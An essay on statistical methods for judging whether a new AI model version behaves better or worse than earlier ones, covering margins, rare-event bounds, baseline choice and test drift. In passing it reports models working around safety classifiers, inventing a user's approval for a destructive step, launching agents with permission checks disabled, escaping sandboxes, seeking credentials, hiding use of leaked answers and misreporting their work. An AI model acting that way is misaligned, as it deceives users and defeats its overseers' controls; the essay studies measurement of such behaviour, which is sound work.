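| 1 | 3 | −3.9 to 5.9 | No | Unsettled |
| 2 | 0.8 | 0.7 to 3.3 | Yes | Changed, but too little to matter |
| 6 | 2 | 2.7 to 9.3 | Yes | Changed, perhaps by enough to matter |
| 9 | 2 | 5.7 to 12.3 | Yes | Changed by enough to matter |

Analysts have to fix the margin in advance, because anyone who has already seen the interval can always choose a margin just wide enough to contain it. The audit also has to be large enough to bring the standard error down to about 1.7 points, which gives an 80% chance of showing equivalence within 5 points if the two versions truly behave alike. In the earlier mistaken-user example, 400 scenarios gave a paired standard error of 2.09 points, so the developer would need about 600. Halving the margin would quadruple that number.

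Showing that no trait has changed is even harder. If an audit scores 30 traits and each has an independent 80% chance of passing when the two versions are identical, the chance that all 30 pass is only 0.8³⁰, or about 0.1%. A developer is more likely to succeed if it limits the claim to a few traits it named beforehand.

In its September 2026 system card, Anthropic often describes models as alike without stating how much they could differ and still count as alike. For example, it calls Mythos 5.1 "on par" with Opus 5 on three measures related to escaping sandboxes, but gives no such limit.

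Anthropic called Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 comparable after the Shade attacker succeeded twice against Fable 5.1 and five times against Opus 5, in 2,800 attempts on each. If the attempts are independent, the 90% interval for the difference runs from a success rate about 0.26 percentage points lower against Fable 5.1 to one 0.05 points higher. The models are therefore equivalent within a margin of half a percentage point. But in relative terms, the rate against Fable 5.1 could be anywhere from about one-eighteenth of the rate against Opus 5 to nearly twice as high. The true uncertainty is probably greater, because the attempts covered only 14 scenarios. Calling the models comparable is justified only if a doubling of such a low rate doesn't matter.

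### When only one direction is harmful

A new version that gives in less often to users who are wrong about drug doses is an improvement. For a trait like this, the developer can use a non-inferiority test, which checks only whether the new version is worse by more than the margin. The test comes from medicine, where researchers use it to show that a cheaper or safer drug isn't much less effective than the existing one. The analyst uses the same 90% interval but compares only its harmful end with the margin.

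Suppose the score falls by 3 points with a standard error of 3 (invented figures), giving an interval of −7.9 to 1.9. With a margin of 5, this doesn't show that the versions are equivalent, because the new one may have improved by more than 5 points. The new version still easily passes the non-inferiority test.

The name is slightly misleading, because a version can be reliably worse and still pass. If the score rises by 2 points with a standard error of 0.8, as in the table, the whole interval lies between 0 and 5. The developer has then accepted a small deterioration, and such losses can add up over several releases.

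Changes in deference need a bound in each direction. A model that defers too much gives payroll files to a stranger who claims to work in IT security, while one that defers too little refuses a reasonable instruction from the business that deploys it. The bounds needn't be equal. If sending out payroll data is the more serious mistake, the developer might allow deference to rise by 3 points but fall by 8.

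Alternatively, the developer can score each fault separately and run a non-inferiority test on each. Anthropic's audit already scores faults separately, and it found that Mythos 5.1 accepted unverifiable authorization more readily than Opus 5 but ignored explicit constraints less. A more deferential model would probably show both changes, though they may have separate causes.

Sycophancy may also need a lower bound, depending on how the developer measures it. Less agreement is always better when a user insists on a false date, but Yu and Rau's results suggest that a reply with no validation loses some of the user's trust when they describe a painful argument with a friend.

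### Behaviour too rare to count

Some behaviours matter even if they occur once in thousands of conversations. Suppose an audit of 4,100 sessions, the number Anthropic ran per model, finds no case of a model disabling its own monitoring (an invented result). The true rate may still be above zero. To find the highest rate consistent with the result, the analyst looks for the rate p at which an audit with no cases would have a 5% chance:

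(1 − p)^4,100 = 0.05, so p ≈ 3 / 4,100 ≈ 0.07%

If each version has no cases in 4,100 sessions, the developer can say that each rate is probably below 0.07%, or 700 cases per million sessions, but not that the two rates are similar. An audit of this size would find no cases about 66% of the time if the true rate were 0.01%, and about 44% of the time if it were 0.02%.

To detect a doubling from 0.01% to 0.02% with 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of a significant result, the developer needs

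n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.0001 + 0.0002) / 0.0001²

This is about 235,000 sessions for each version, or 57 times as many as Anthropic ran.

In its review of the draft system card, Mythos 5 wrote that the list of the audit's blind spots left out some known gaps, including thin coverage of certain rare but serious behaviours. Anthropic replied that its internal discussion had mainly concerned behaviours so rare that "no feasible number of investigations could characterize them well". It considers this an inherent limitation of behavioural testing.

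A developer can sometimes make a rare behaviour more common in tests by choosing scenarios that provoke it. Anthropic found that giving models tasks that were impossible without leaving the sandbox led them to try to leave it. If such scenarios raised a behaviour's rate to 10% in the old version and 20% in the new one (invented figures), about 200 sessions per version would be enough to detect the difference. The developer would still have to assume that a difference under provocation also exists in ordinary use.

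The other approach is to monitor real use, which provides far more conversations than any audit. Anthropic uses automated monitoring on its staff's use and on test transcripts. It found that Fable 5.1 worked around safety classifiers in less than 0.01% of completions (single responses from the model). In one case, a destructive operation required the user's explicit approval, and Fable 5.1 quoted the user giving it, but the user had never written those words. Fable 5.1 tried to launch other agents with permission checks turned off even less often, in less than 0.001% of completions.

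These rates can't be compared directly with an audit's, because one audit session can contain many completions. They are also upper limits and cover only what the automated system detected. Anthropic's conclusion that Fable 5.1 gets around restrictions at a rate "probably below" that of Mythos 5 is suitably cautious. Monitoring can't replace tests before release, because a serious behaviour that first appears in monitoring has already happened in real use.

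### The EU's "similarly safe or safer" models

European regulation gives developers a practical reason to claim that a new model is no worse than an old one. Developers can use the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety and security chapter covers only models with "systemic risk", so it applies to a small number of providers of the most advanced models, according to the European Commission. These developers must normally have independent outsiders evaluate a model, unless it is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The exemption can also remove the duty to publish summaries of safety reports, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

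The developer must meet three conditions for each risk. It must not foresee any materially different way for the new model to cause harm. The new model's scores on relevant lightweight benchmarks must all be no higher than the reference model's, "within a negligible margin of error". And the developer must know of no difference between the models, including in their behavioral tendencies, that could foreseeably cause a material increase in risk.

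The benchmark condition resembles a non-inferiority test, because only a higher score counts against the model. This works for a test of dangerous knowledge but not for a test of deference, where a lower score can also be a problem. A developer would have to use the other two conditions to consider harmful decreases.

The phrase "within a negligible margin of error" is ambiguous. It could mean that the new model may exceed the reference by a negligible amount, or that any excess within the measurement error counts as equal. Under the second reading, poor testing would make it easier to pass. Suppose the reference model scores 20% on a test of dangerous knowledge and the new one scores 24% (invented figures). If the standard error of the difference is 3 points, the excess is within the 95% margin of error of 5.9 points, so the new model passes. If a more careful developer got the standard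 error down to 1 point, the same excess would be significant and the model would fail.

Another sentence in the European Commission's text counts against that interpretation. It requires developers to allow for uncertainty, including measurement error, with a "sufficiently wide safety margin", so a less precise test should make it harder to qualify. A non-inferiority test works this way. If a rise of up to 2 points would not materially increase the risk, a developer with a standard error of 1 could accept an observed rise of up to about 0.4 points. With a standard error of 3, the new model would have to score at least 2.9 points below the reference.

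The Code therefore contains most of the logic of such a test but not the numbers. Its nearest equivalent to a smallest change of interest is a "material increase" in risk, but the definition doesn't specify how large that is or how confident the developer must be. The test needs a numerical allowance for chance differences, because all the benchmark scores have to pass. If the new model were identical to the old one and both took ten independent tests, the chance that the new one scored no higher on any of them would be only about 0.1%, ignoring ties.

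Meeting the definition also doesn't prove that a model is safe. A model released before the chapter was published can serve as the reference without going through the Code's full risk assessment, as long as the developer knows it well and has no reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable. A new model could therefore qualify because it resembles an older one that nobody had fully assessed.

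## Which earlier version should be the baseline?

Suppose three successive versions of a model give way to mistaken users in 20%, 10% and 18% of conversations (invented figures). The third is 8 points worse than the second but 2 points better than the first. Its developer could truthfully announce an improvement or a deterioration, so it should choose the baseline before it sees the scores. It has four main options:

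| Baseline | What the comparison detects | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Previous version | A sudden change at one release | Slow drift over several releases |
| One fixed early version | The total change since then | The loss of an improvement made in between |
| Best version so far on the trait | The loss of an earlier improvement | Little, but it exaggerates deterioration |
| Band built from several predecessors | A version that is unusual for its family | Moderate changes and steady trends |

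The previous version is a good baseline for a release decision, because many users will move from that version to the new one. The two versions are also likely to be similar, so more of the judge model's bias cancels out when they are compared. The best version so far makes sense as a baseline only when either more or less of the trait is clearly better, which isn't the case for deference or risk appetite.

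### Drift too slow to notice

In an invented example, an audit scores risk appetite as the share of scenarios in which a model takes a hard-to-reverse step without asking. The first version does so in 10% of scenarios, and the rate rises by 3 points with each release. The audit uses the 4.2-point threshold calculated earlier.

| Release after the first | Score | Change from previous version | Change from first version |
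|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13% | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | 16% | 3 | 6 |
| 3 | 19% | 3 | 9 |
| 4 | 22% | 3 | 12 |
| 5 | 25% | 3 | 15 |

A developer that compares each version only with the previous one finds no reliable change five times in a row, even though the score rises by 15 points in total. If it compares each version with the first, the change passes the threshold at the second release.

Real scores are noisy, so a true rise of 3 points has about a 29% chance of passing the threshold, and at least one of the five rises probably would (the chance is 82% if the comparisons are independent). But the developer would then see one or two isolated rises among several that looked like noise, and might well attribute them to whatever it had changed in those releases. Comparing with the first version instead gives an 80% chance of passing the threshold at the second release and a 99% chance at the third.

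The fisheries scientist Daniel Pauly described a similar problem in a one-page 1995 essay. He argued that each generation of researchers treated the fish stocks at the start of their own careers as normal, and so missed how much the sea had changed over several generations. He called this "shifting baseline syndrome".

Medicine is a closer parallel because it has a formal test at each step. Beryl and Vach (2011), in *Is there a danger of “biocreep” with non-inferiority trials?*, describe a cycle in which a slightly inferior treatment passes a non-inferiority trial and becomes the comparison for the next one, so treatments get less effective over time. *Non-adherence in non-inferiority trials* illustrates this with four successive treatments that are 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% less effective than the original standard.

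Strict margins should limit the decline, but researchers may choose wide ones to avoid the time and cost of a very large trial. *Choice of Non-Inferiority (NI) Margins Does Not Protect against Degradation*, an observational study of registered and published trials, concludes that on average the margins don't prevent treatments from getting worse.

Biocreep is more likely when some patients in each group get the other group's treatment, because this makes the treatments look more alike. If 10% of participants switch, the chance of wrongly accepting an inferior treatment can rise from 2.5% to between 8% and 10%, according to *Non-adherence in non-inferiority trials*. Model versions can also look more alike when their safeguards pass requests to an older model, as Fable 5.1's do. In a hypothetical case where two versions pass the same 40% of requests to one older model, a 5-point difference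 between their own answers shrinks to 3 points in the scores.

*A victim of its own progress*, a paper on migraine drugs, recommends basing the margin partly on the original trials that compared the older drug with a placebo. A model developer could similarly set two limits, such as a rise of at most 3 points per release and at most 5 points since a fixed version. In the risk example, the first release would stay within both limits, but the second would exceed the 5-point limit.

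The fixed version also has to be a sensible standard. *Equivalence and non-inferiority trials in the evaluation of non-pharmacological interventions* points out that researchers usually learn very little from showing that two poorly tested treatments are equivalent. A developer should therefore choose a version that it has tested thoroughly and found acceptable, which may not be the oldest one. If it later has good reason to replace that version, such as deciding that its agents should ask permission less often, it should publish the total change up to that point. Otherwise, the drift can start again unnoticed.

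### A band from several predecessors

With several predecessors, the developer can ask whether the new version is unusual for its family. A 95% prediction band gives the range in which the next score should fall if the new version comes from the same distribution as the earlier ones:

mean of predecessors ± t × standard deviation × √(1 + 1/n)

n is the number of predecessors. Under the square root, the 1 allows for the new version's departure from the family average, and the 1/n allows for error in estimating that average. As before, t replaces 1.96 because the standard deviation is also an estimate.

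Suppose four predecessors average 20% on a trait, with a standard deviation of 2 points (invented figures). With four versions, t is 3.18, so the band extends 3.18 × 2 × √1.25, or about 7.1 points, on either side of the mean. The new version could score anywhere from 12.9% to 27.1% without looking unusual.

Most of that width comes from having so few versions. Four scores give only a rough estimate of how much a family varies, so t has to be large to allow for the possibility that they fell close together by chance. With the same standard deviation, the band would extend 31 points either side with two predecessors, 9.9 with three and 4.7 with ten. Few families have ten comparable versions, and the oldest of those would probably come from a very different training process.

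A rise of 5 points from the previous version would pass the 4.2-point threshold but could still fall inside the band. Both results can be right, because the version may have changed, but by no more than its predecessors usually did. Falling inside the band is less reassuring if the family has always been erratic.

A steady trend violates the band's main assumption, that the order of the versions doesn't matter. In the risk example, the first four versions score 10%, 13%, 16% and 19%. Their mean is 14.5% and their standard deviation is 3.9 percentage points, so the band runs from about 0.7% to 28.3%. The next two versions score 22% and 25%, which both fall inside the band. The trend goes undetected because it inflated the standard deviation and so widened the band.

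A simple remedy is to look at the order of the scores. If six versions differed only by chance, every ordering would be equally likely, and the chance of the scores rising at every step would be 1 in 720. Noisy scores rarely do this, but a rank test such as Mann–Kendall allows for an occasional dip because it counts how many pairs of versions are in rising order.

### Unusually good predecessors

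A version with an exceptionally good score tends to have a worse-scoring successor, even if nothing has gone wrong in training, because of regression to the mean. As an invented example, suppose the true levels of a trait in a model family vary around 20% with a standard deviation of 2 points, and the audit adds an error with a standard deviation of 1.5 points. True differences then account for 64% of the variance in scores. If a version scores an unusually good 15%, the score is probably partly luck, and our best estimate of its true level is 20 − 0.64 × 5, or 16.8%.

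If the developer audits the same weights again, the score will rise by 1.8 points on average. If the next version is typical of the family, it will score about 20%, which is 5 points worse than its predecessor's original score and enough to exceed the threshold. Scoring the old version again removes the 1.8 points of luck. The other 3.2 points are a real difference that users may notice, but it would be a mistake to look for the cause only in the new version's training, because the old version was the unusual one.

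Opus 5 was Anthropic's best scorer when it came out, and its score may have been partly luck. We'd expect a slightly worse result for Mythos 5.1 if it were an ordinary successor. Auditing Opus 5 again for that comparison should have removed most of the luck, though some could remain if both audits used scenarios that happened to suit Opus 5.

Comparing each new version with the best-scoring one so far makes this problem worse. Suppose five versions all have a true level of 20% and the audit's error is again 1.5 points. On average, the lowest of their five scores will be about 18.3%, so a sixth identical version will look 1.7 points worse. The chance that it wrongly exceeds the 4.2-point threshold for deterioration rises from 2.5% to about 9%. The developer can avoid this by auditing the best-scoring version again and using only the new score.

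#### Errors in the baseline score

A fixed baseline carries a different risk. If the developer audits the first version once and the score comes out 2 points too low, every later version will look 2 points worse than it should. Because the results all share this error, they may seem to confirm each other. Auditing a fixed baseline repeatedly is therefore worthwhile, since it improves every later comparison. With nine audits of the baseline and one of each new version, the threshold falls from 4.2 points to 3.1.

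Repeating a test doesn't correct for wrong settings. Gray Swan found that some of its results for earlier system cards were mislabelled. A change in the defaults of Anthropic's interface had left "thinking" (reasoning before the answer) switched on in runs of Claude 5 models labelled "without thinking". In the corrected computer-use tests, attacks on Opus 5 succeeded 0.18% of the time with thinking and 3.57% without. Someone who used a mislabelled figure near 0.18% as the "without thinking" baseline could report a twentyfold deterioration in a model that hadn't changed.

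### Families with several branches

Many developers sell models of several sizes at once, so "the previous version" can mean different things. Anthropic released its mid-sized Sonnet 5.5 in late September 2026, within a week of the larger Opus 5.5 and about three months after Sonnet 5.

For people who already use Sonnet 5, the last model of the same size is the natural baseline. Comparing with Opus 5.5, the most recent release, might reveal the effect of a recent change in training, but the difference would also include the effect of size. Comparing with the sibling that does best on the trait shows whether customers who choose the smaller model get worse behaviour. I'd use the last model of the same size as the main baseline and report the comparison with the best sibling beside it, because that sibling shows what the developer already knows how to achieve.

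The choice of baseline changes the verdict on Mythos 5.1, as the comparison of the 2026 releases showed. Anthropic's results also vary by measure:

| Measure | Mythos 5.1 against Opus 5 | Mythos 5.1 against Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Overall misaligned behaviour | Slightly worse | Better |
| Reasoning that is unfaithful or hard to follow | Slightly worse | Better |
| Accepting unverifiable authorization | Worse | About the same |
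| Attempts to escape the sandbox | About the same | Better |
| Using a leaked answer without telling the user | Better | No clear difference |

The last row comes from a separate test, in which the files already contained the solution to a coding task. Mythos 5.1 used a leaked answer without saying so 70.1% of the time. Opus 5 did so more often, so it was the more lenient baseline on this test, although it was the stricter one overall. A developer that wants to compare a new model with the best sibling has to choose that sibling separately for each trait.

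When Mythos 5 came out, Anthropic reported that its scores on coding and computer-use safety tests were between those of Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview. Whether it was an improvement therefore depended on which of those two models was the baseline.

Users may also skip versions. Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, the company's list of active and retired models, recommends that people who use Opus 4.5 move to Opus 5.5, which means skipping Opus 4.6, 4.7, 4.8 and 5. If risk appetite had risen by 3 points at each release, as in the invented example, these users would see a 15-point rise at once. The developer could measure such jumps by comparing each recommended replacement with the model it replaces.

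### Old versions that are no longer available

A fixed baseline is useful only while somebody can still run it. Anthropic gives at least 60 days' notice before it retires a publicly released model, and requests to the model fail once it is retired. It retired Opus 4.1 exactly a year after the date in the model's name. In early December 2026, the oldest Claude models it still offered were Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.5, both from autumn 2025. Amazon and Google set their own retirement dates for some of the services they run, so a model Anthropic has retired may stay available there longer.

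Anthropic acknowledges that researchers lose access to models they need for comparative studies. *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) explains that the cost and complexity of offering models to the public grow roughly in proportion to the number of models. Anthropic promised to keep the weights of every publicly released model, and of future models it uses heavily internally, for at least as long as the company exists. Opus 3, retired in January 2026, was the first model to go through Anthropic's full retirement process, according to *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*.

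Old Claude versions are mainly useful as baselines to Anthropic, which can restart one and put it through a new audit. To reproduce the version that people used, Anthropic would also need the old system prompt, safeguards and serving software. The company hopes to make past models publicly available again but hasn't promised to. Outsiders can keep their own baseline for open-weight models, which anyone can download.

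If a baseline version is about to become unavailable, an outside tester should audit it several times and keep the transcripts. Adding up the changes between successive versions is a poor substitute for comparing a new version directly with the baseline. If each comparison uses fresh audits of both versions, the standard error of the total over five releases is 2.12 × √5, or 4.7 points, compared with 2.12 for a direct comparison. The test would also have to stay the same across all the releases.

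### Same name, different model

Even if an old version is still available, it may not behave as it did when the tester first scored it. Developers often give a version a dated name, which should always refer to the same snapshot of the weights, and sometimes an undated name as well. For example, claude-opus-4-5-20251101 is also available as claude-opus-4-5. The developer may later point an undated name at a newer snapshot. In April 2025, "GPT-4o" in ChatGPT referred to two different versions within a few days. Anthropic has left dates out of its model names since Opus 4.6, so a tester can't tell from the name when the snapshot was made.

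The system prompt matters too. When Anthropic tested Mythos 5.1 on claude.ai, the safety instructions in the system prompt made the model handle harmful requests better. Comparing an old version on the website with a new one through the API would therefore mix the effect of the system prompt with any change between versions.

Testers should also record the thinking and effort settings, which control how much a model reasons before it answers. They can't always match the old settings. Anthropic removed the temperature control from the October 2026 version of its interface, and newer models already accepted only the default value. A tester who audited Opus 4.5 at temperature zero can't test Opus 5.5 the same way, and would have to score Opus 4.5 again at the default temperature before its planned retirement in January 2027.

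Fallback models can also change. Opus 4.8 answers some of the requests sent to Fable 5.1. Anthropic may retire Opus 4.8 as early as 28 May 2027, but it has promised to keep Fable 5.1 until at least 1 September. Unless Anthropic keeps Opus 4.8 running as the fallback, Fable 5.1 will need a different one, and its audit scores could shift.

#### Faults in serving

Software faults can also alter a baseline. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three bugs that made Claude's answers worse in August and September 2025. The first sent some Sonnet 4 requests to servers set up for much longer conversations. It affected 0.8% of requests from 5 August. After a routine change in how Anthropic distributed traffic, it affected 16% in the worst hour of 31 August.

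The second bug occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers or caused obvious errors in code. The third, a compiler bug, sometimes made the system drop the most probable next word. It depended on unrelated details, such as which operations had run just before, so the same prompt could work once and fail the next time.

Suppose a fault like the first raised the rate of giving way from 20% to 40% (invented figures) in the conversations it affected. With 16% of conversations affected, the overall score would rise by 3.2 points, which is enough to distort a comparison but below the 4.2-point threshold. The errors would also cluster, because follow-ups to a misrouted request usually went to the same wrong server.

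Anthropic's evaluations didn't detect the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Users began complaining in early August, but the company couldn't at first distinguish these complaints from the usual ones. It has since developed more sensitive evaluations and said it would run them continuously on the systems that serve customers.

Testers can reduce the risk by alternating sessions of the old and new versions over several days, so that a general fault affects both. This doesn't help with a fault that affects only one model.

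### Checking that an interface serves the same model

Outsiders can't inspect the weights behind an interface, but they can test whether its output has changed. *Model Equality Testing* (2024) does this by comparing two samples. The tester sends the same prompts on two occasions, or to two providers, and uses a statistical test to check whether both sets of answers could plausibly come from the same distribution.

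*Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) applied the method to three unofficial resellers of well-known models. At one reseller, answers from the models sold as GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5 differed significantly from those of the official models on maths and science questions. According to the paper, passing the test doesn't prove that a reseller is honest, because the test covers only the answers in the sample.

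A more sensitive method uses the probabilities a model assigns to possible next words, which some interfaces return with the answer. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) send the single letter "x" several times and record the probabilities for the first word of the reply. The probabilities fluctuate slightly even when the model hasn't changed, so they compare the averages from two dates with a permutation test.

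The researchers tested the method on 290 slightly altered copies of five small models. They measured how often an altered copy looked more different from the original than another sample of the original did. Guessing would score 0.5, while their method scored 0.915 and model equality testing scored 0.670. Their method could detect a single step of extra training. Hourly checks would cost about $0.14 a year at GPT-4.1's prices, compared with $146 for model equality testing.

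Researchers monitored 189 real interfaces every hour for more than four months. Interfaces from the provider Fireworks changed about 2.2 times a year on average, and those from Chutes about 0.8 times. If changes occur at random, an interface used as a baseline for a year would have an 89% chance of changing at least once at the Fireworks rate and a 55% chance at the Chutes rate. The changes may be in the hardware or software rather than the weights. A developer's own interface may also change less often than one run by a hosting company.

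In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) report that only 23% of the interfaces they could reach through OpenRouter, a service that connects users to many providers, returned probabilities. For the rest, they look for prompts on which the model is almost evenly split between two first words, because a tiny change in the weights can then change which word is more likely. To find such prompts, they send random inputs three times each at the lowest temperature and keep those that get different replies. Finding enough took fewer than 1,500 requests on most of the interfaces they tested, and the method costs about a thirtieth as much as earlier ones that use only the text of the replies. But it needs a low temperature, so it won't work on current Claude models.

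These methods detect any systematic change, including harmless changes to the serving settings. If the weights are public, a tester can instead compare the API's answers with those of a local copy. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) does this with prompts that look like ordinary traffic, so a dishonest provider can't recognise the test prompts and send them to the genuine model.

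*API-TAIL* (2026) also uses a local copy and tries to ignore legitimate differences in settings. It first adjusts for shifts that affect all the answers, then counts the individual answers that would still be very surprising from the claimed model. Among 26 apparently honest interfaces, it raised false alarms in at most 6.9% of simulated checks on any one of them. The table gives the chance of detecting a provider that secretly answers 10% of requests for Qwen3.8-27B with another model, using 200 requests:

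| Substitute model | Short answers, fixed settings | Longer answers, provider's default settings |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B, from an outside provider | 33% | 69% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, from the developer's platform | 42% | 0% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 73% | 100% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 83% | 99% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 100% | 100% |

Qwen3.6-27B, the previous release of the same size, is the hardest substitute to detect. This weakness is especially serious when comparing versions, because mixing up a model and its predecessor would make the two look more alike than they are.

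A positive result from any of these checks doesn't mean that a trait has changed. A single training step can alter the probabilities after the letter "x" without making the model any more sycophantic. The checks can also miss a real change, since a one-letter prompt would never trigger a safeguard that acts only on questions about cybersecurity. They take little effort to run and are most useful as a signal that it's time to audit the baseline again.

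## What if the test has changed between releases?

Even if a developer keeps an old version unchanged, comparing it with a new one can be misleading if the test changed between the two measurements. This change in the test is called evaluation drift. For example, if a new audit gives models more opportunities to flatter, the next version will score higher on sycophancy than its predecessor did on the old audit, even if the two behave identically.

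Developers usually have good reasons for changing a test. Old scenarios become too easy, stronger investigator models find more faults, and new kinds of incidents require measures that the old test didn't include.

### The parts that drift

Six parts of an audit can change: the scenarios, the investigator, the judge, the tools and sandboxes, the effort settings, and the scoring instructions.

A change in the scoring instructions is easy to overlook because the name of a measure often stays the same. In its card for Opus 4.8, Anthropic defined sycophancy as unprompted "excessive praise or validation of bad ideas". The definition in the Mythos 5.1 card also counts excessive contrition, so a model that keeps apologising for a typo could get a perfect score in the first audit and a poor one in the second. The definition of reckless tool use is identical in both cards.

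A simple adjustment can't correct for effort settings, because they affect models differently. In one of Gray Swan's prompt injection tests, attacks on Sonnet 5 succeeded 19% of the time when the model reasoned before acting and 40% when it didn't. Attacks on Opus 5 succeeded slightly more often with reasoning (91%) than without it (85%). In the audit of Mythos 5.1, Anthropic let the investigator adjust the tested model's thinking and effort, so these settings could vary from session to session.

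New features in a model can also change the test. Opus 4.8 accepts new system messages in the middle of a conversation, and Anthropic let the investigator use this feature. The investigator can't run exactly the same test on a version without it.

Changing the judge can make the same behaviour look better or worse. In LinuxArena, an agent working on a real Linux machine tries to complete a harmful side task without a monitor model noticing. For the Mythos 5.1 system card, Anthropic replaced the monitor with Opus 4.8, gave it a new prompt, and had it reason before every verdict. If the new monitor is better at spotting sabotage, a model that hides sabotage as well as its predecessor will succeed less often than the predecessor did in an older card.

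### Anthropic's audit in 2026

The table gives the size of the audit for three releases and the models that ran it. The counts for Mythos Preview come from *Automated Behavioral Audit*, and the rest come from Anthropic's cards.

| Model tested | Sessions per model | Scenarios | Investigators | Judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 2,300 | 1,150 | Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview | The same two models |
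| Opus 4.8 | 2,600 | 1,300 | Mythos Preview and a variant of Opus 4.7 without safeguards | The same two models |
| Mythos 5.1 | 4,100 | 2,100 | Mythos 5 and a variant of it without safeguards | Mythos 5 |

The audit of Opus 4.8 had about 150 more scenarios than the audit of Mythos Preview, and one of the two judges was different, though Anthropic describes both audits as using the same version of the evaluation. Anthropic explains only 23 of the added scenarios, which start from real internal sessions in which a model had a good opportunity to undermine the company's safety work.

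Adding 150 scenarios can shift the average score enough to affect a comparison between models. Suppose the new scenarios score 3 points higher (an invented figure) on average than the other 1,150. The overall average then rises by 3 × 150 / 1,300, or 0.35 points. *Automated Behavioral Audit* puts Mythos Preview at about 1.38 out of 10 for misbehaviour in coding sandboxes and the earlier models at 1.84 to 2.0. The smallest of those gaps is about 0.46 points, so the new scenarios alone could produce a shift nearly as large.

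The number of measures also grew, from 42 in the audit section for Opus 4.8 to 60 in the one for Mythos 5.1. The closest measure to deference, accepting unverifiable authorization, appears only in the later list. The April card for Mythos Preview was written before that measure appeared, so it has no score to show whether deference has risen since. The extra measures could also affect scores on the old ones if the judge scores them all in one pass, because it may read less carefully for each.

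The audit kept changing after Mythos 5.1. Three weeks later, Anthropic said it had broadened its alignment testing for Opus 5.5 to cover longer tasks, impossible tasks and scenarios based on real incidents. Franzen (2026), in *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 5.5, beating Fable 5.1 on key agentic benchmarks*, reports roughly 2,000 scenarios, about the same as for Mythos 5.1, so a similar number of scenarios doesn't guarantee a similar test. In November, the Mythos 5.2 card had a section on whether the model publishes harmful content to public package registries, according to thezvi's contents list. The Mythos 5.1 card has no such section.

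Published descriptions of a test can also be wrong. In June 2026, Anthropic corrected its card for Mythos 5. The card had described a change in the grading of BenchCAD, a capability benchmark, but the published scores came from runs that didn't yet include it. A reader who adjusted for the change would have introduced an error.

### Scores from different cards

Anthropic runs older models through the current audit, so scores within one of its audit charts are comparable, but average scores from different system cards are not. For example, Mythos Preview's April score of about 1.4 for overall misaligned behaviour can't be compared with a score from September, when the audit had nearly twice as many scenarios and a different judge.

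Other tests in the Mythos 5.1 card vary in how well they can be compared with earlier cards:

| Test | What changed | Comparable with earlier cards? |
|---|---|---|
| Behavioural audit | Scenarios, investigators, judges and some definitions | No |
| Gray Swan's prompt-injection benchmark | Nine new scenarios, 670 new attacks, and standard safeguards now switched on | No |
| LinuxArena | Monitor and prompts | No |
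| Shade attacks on coding | A second, stronger attacker, and corrected thinking settings | Only with the same attacker and correct settings |
| MASK | Same public set of questions | Probably, if the model settings match |

Even within one card, two charts can come from different tests. To measure the effect of safeguards, Anthropic used about 720 conversation-only scenarios in which the investigator made up all the tool results. The main audit had 2,100 scenarios and included real sandboxes. If Mythos 5.1 scores differently in the two charts, the difference may come from the scenarios as well as the safeguards.

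Some models appear in several cards, so readers can estimate drift. Anthropic included Mythos 5 and Sonnet 5 in the audit of Opus 5 in July and again in the audit of Mythos 5.1 in September. If Mythos 5 scored 1.50 in the first chart and 1.62 in the second (invented figures), the test became 0.12 points harsher on that model. If Sonnet 5 gives a similar estimate, readers can roughly correct the July scores.

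### Fixed and changing environments

Anthropic's search for credential misuse during training shows how misleading a change of environments can be. The classifier flagged fewer than 0.01% of episodes for every model in the fixed set of older environments, but 0.43% of episodes across Mythos 5.1's full training mix. Someone who compared the 0.43% rate with an older model's rate in the fixed set would report at least a fortyfold increase.

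But the full mix included newer environments that weren't available to the older models, and nobody knows how they would have behaved there. The newer environments may simply have offered more credentials to find. When Anthropic later built a separate test with login screens, every production Claude model went looking for credentials, so we can't assume the older ones would have behaved better.

The fixed set doesn't prove that nothing changed, either. Every model scores close to zero on it, so it can't show an improvement, and it can't reveal misbehaviour that only newer environments make possible. A developer needs some fixed environments to detect change and some new ones to find new problems. Running a few older versions in the new environments makes those useful for comparison too.

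Another classifier looked for episodes in which a model's final report contradicted what it had done. Opus 4.6 did this in 0.59% of episodes in the shared environments but about 0.45% over its full mix. Mythos 5.1's rate in the shared environments was 0.18%. For this behaviour, the choice between the two measures hardly affects the conclusion, because newer models have lower rates on both.

Anthropic doesn't compare rates of attempted cheating between models that trained in different environments, because the rates depend heavily on the environment and because it is often unclear whether an attempt was wrong. In the environments that Mythos 5.1 shared with the most recent models, the classifier flagged attempts to cheat in roughly 20% to 28% of episodes.

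#### Repairs and new instructions

Repairing a test can remove the opportunity to observe the behaviour it was measuring. The outside partner that caught Fable 5.1 and Fable 5 reading files outside their sandbox fixed the hole before testing Opus 5, so Anthropic has no evidence of what Opus 5 would have done. Recording zero incidents for Opus 5 would make it look more careful than the other two, although it never had the opportunity to do the same thing. A tester that repairs a sandbox could keep a copy of the flawed one on an isolated machine for later comparisons, but these would still need thousands of runs because the event is so rare.

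Monitoring of real use has a similar problem. The possible rise in Fable 5.1's distortion of users' intentions coincided with changes to Anthropic's safeguards and its instructions to other agents. Those changes might have had the same effect on the older model. Anthropic could test this by running the older model with the new instructions and the new model with the old ones.

### Linking runs

A linking run puts an old version through a new test, or a new version through an old one, so that the two tests' scores can be compared. In this invented example, the scores are the percentage of scenarios in which a model gives way to a mistaken user:

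| | Old test | New test | Effect of changing the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version | 20 | 26 | +6 |
| New version | 19 | 24 | +5 |
| Change between versions | −1 | −2 | |

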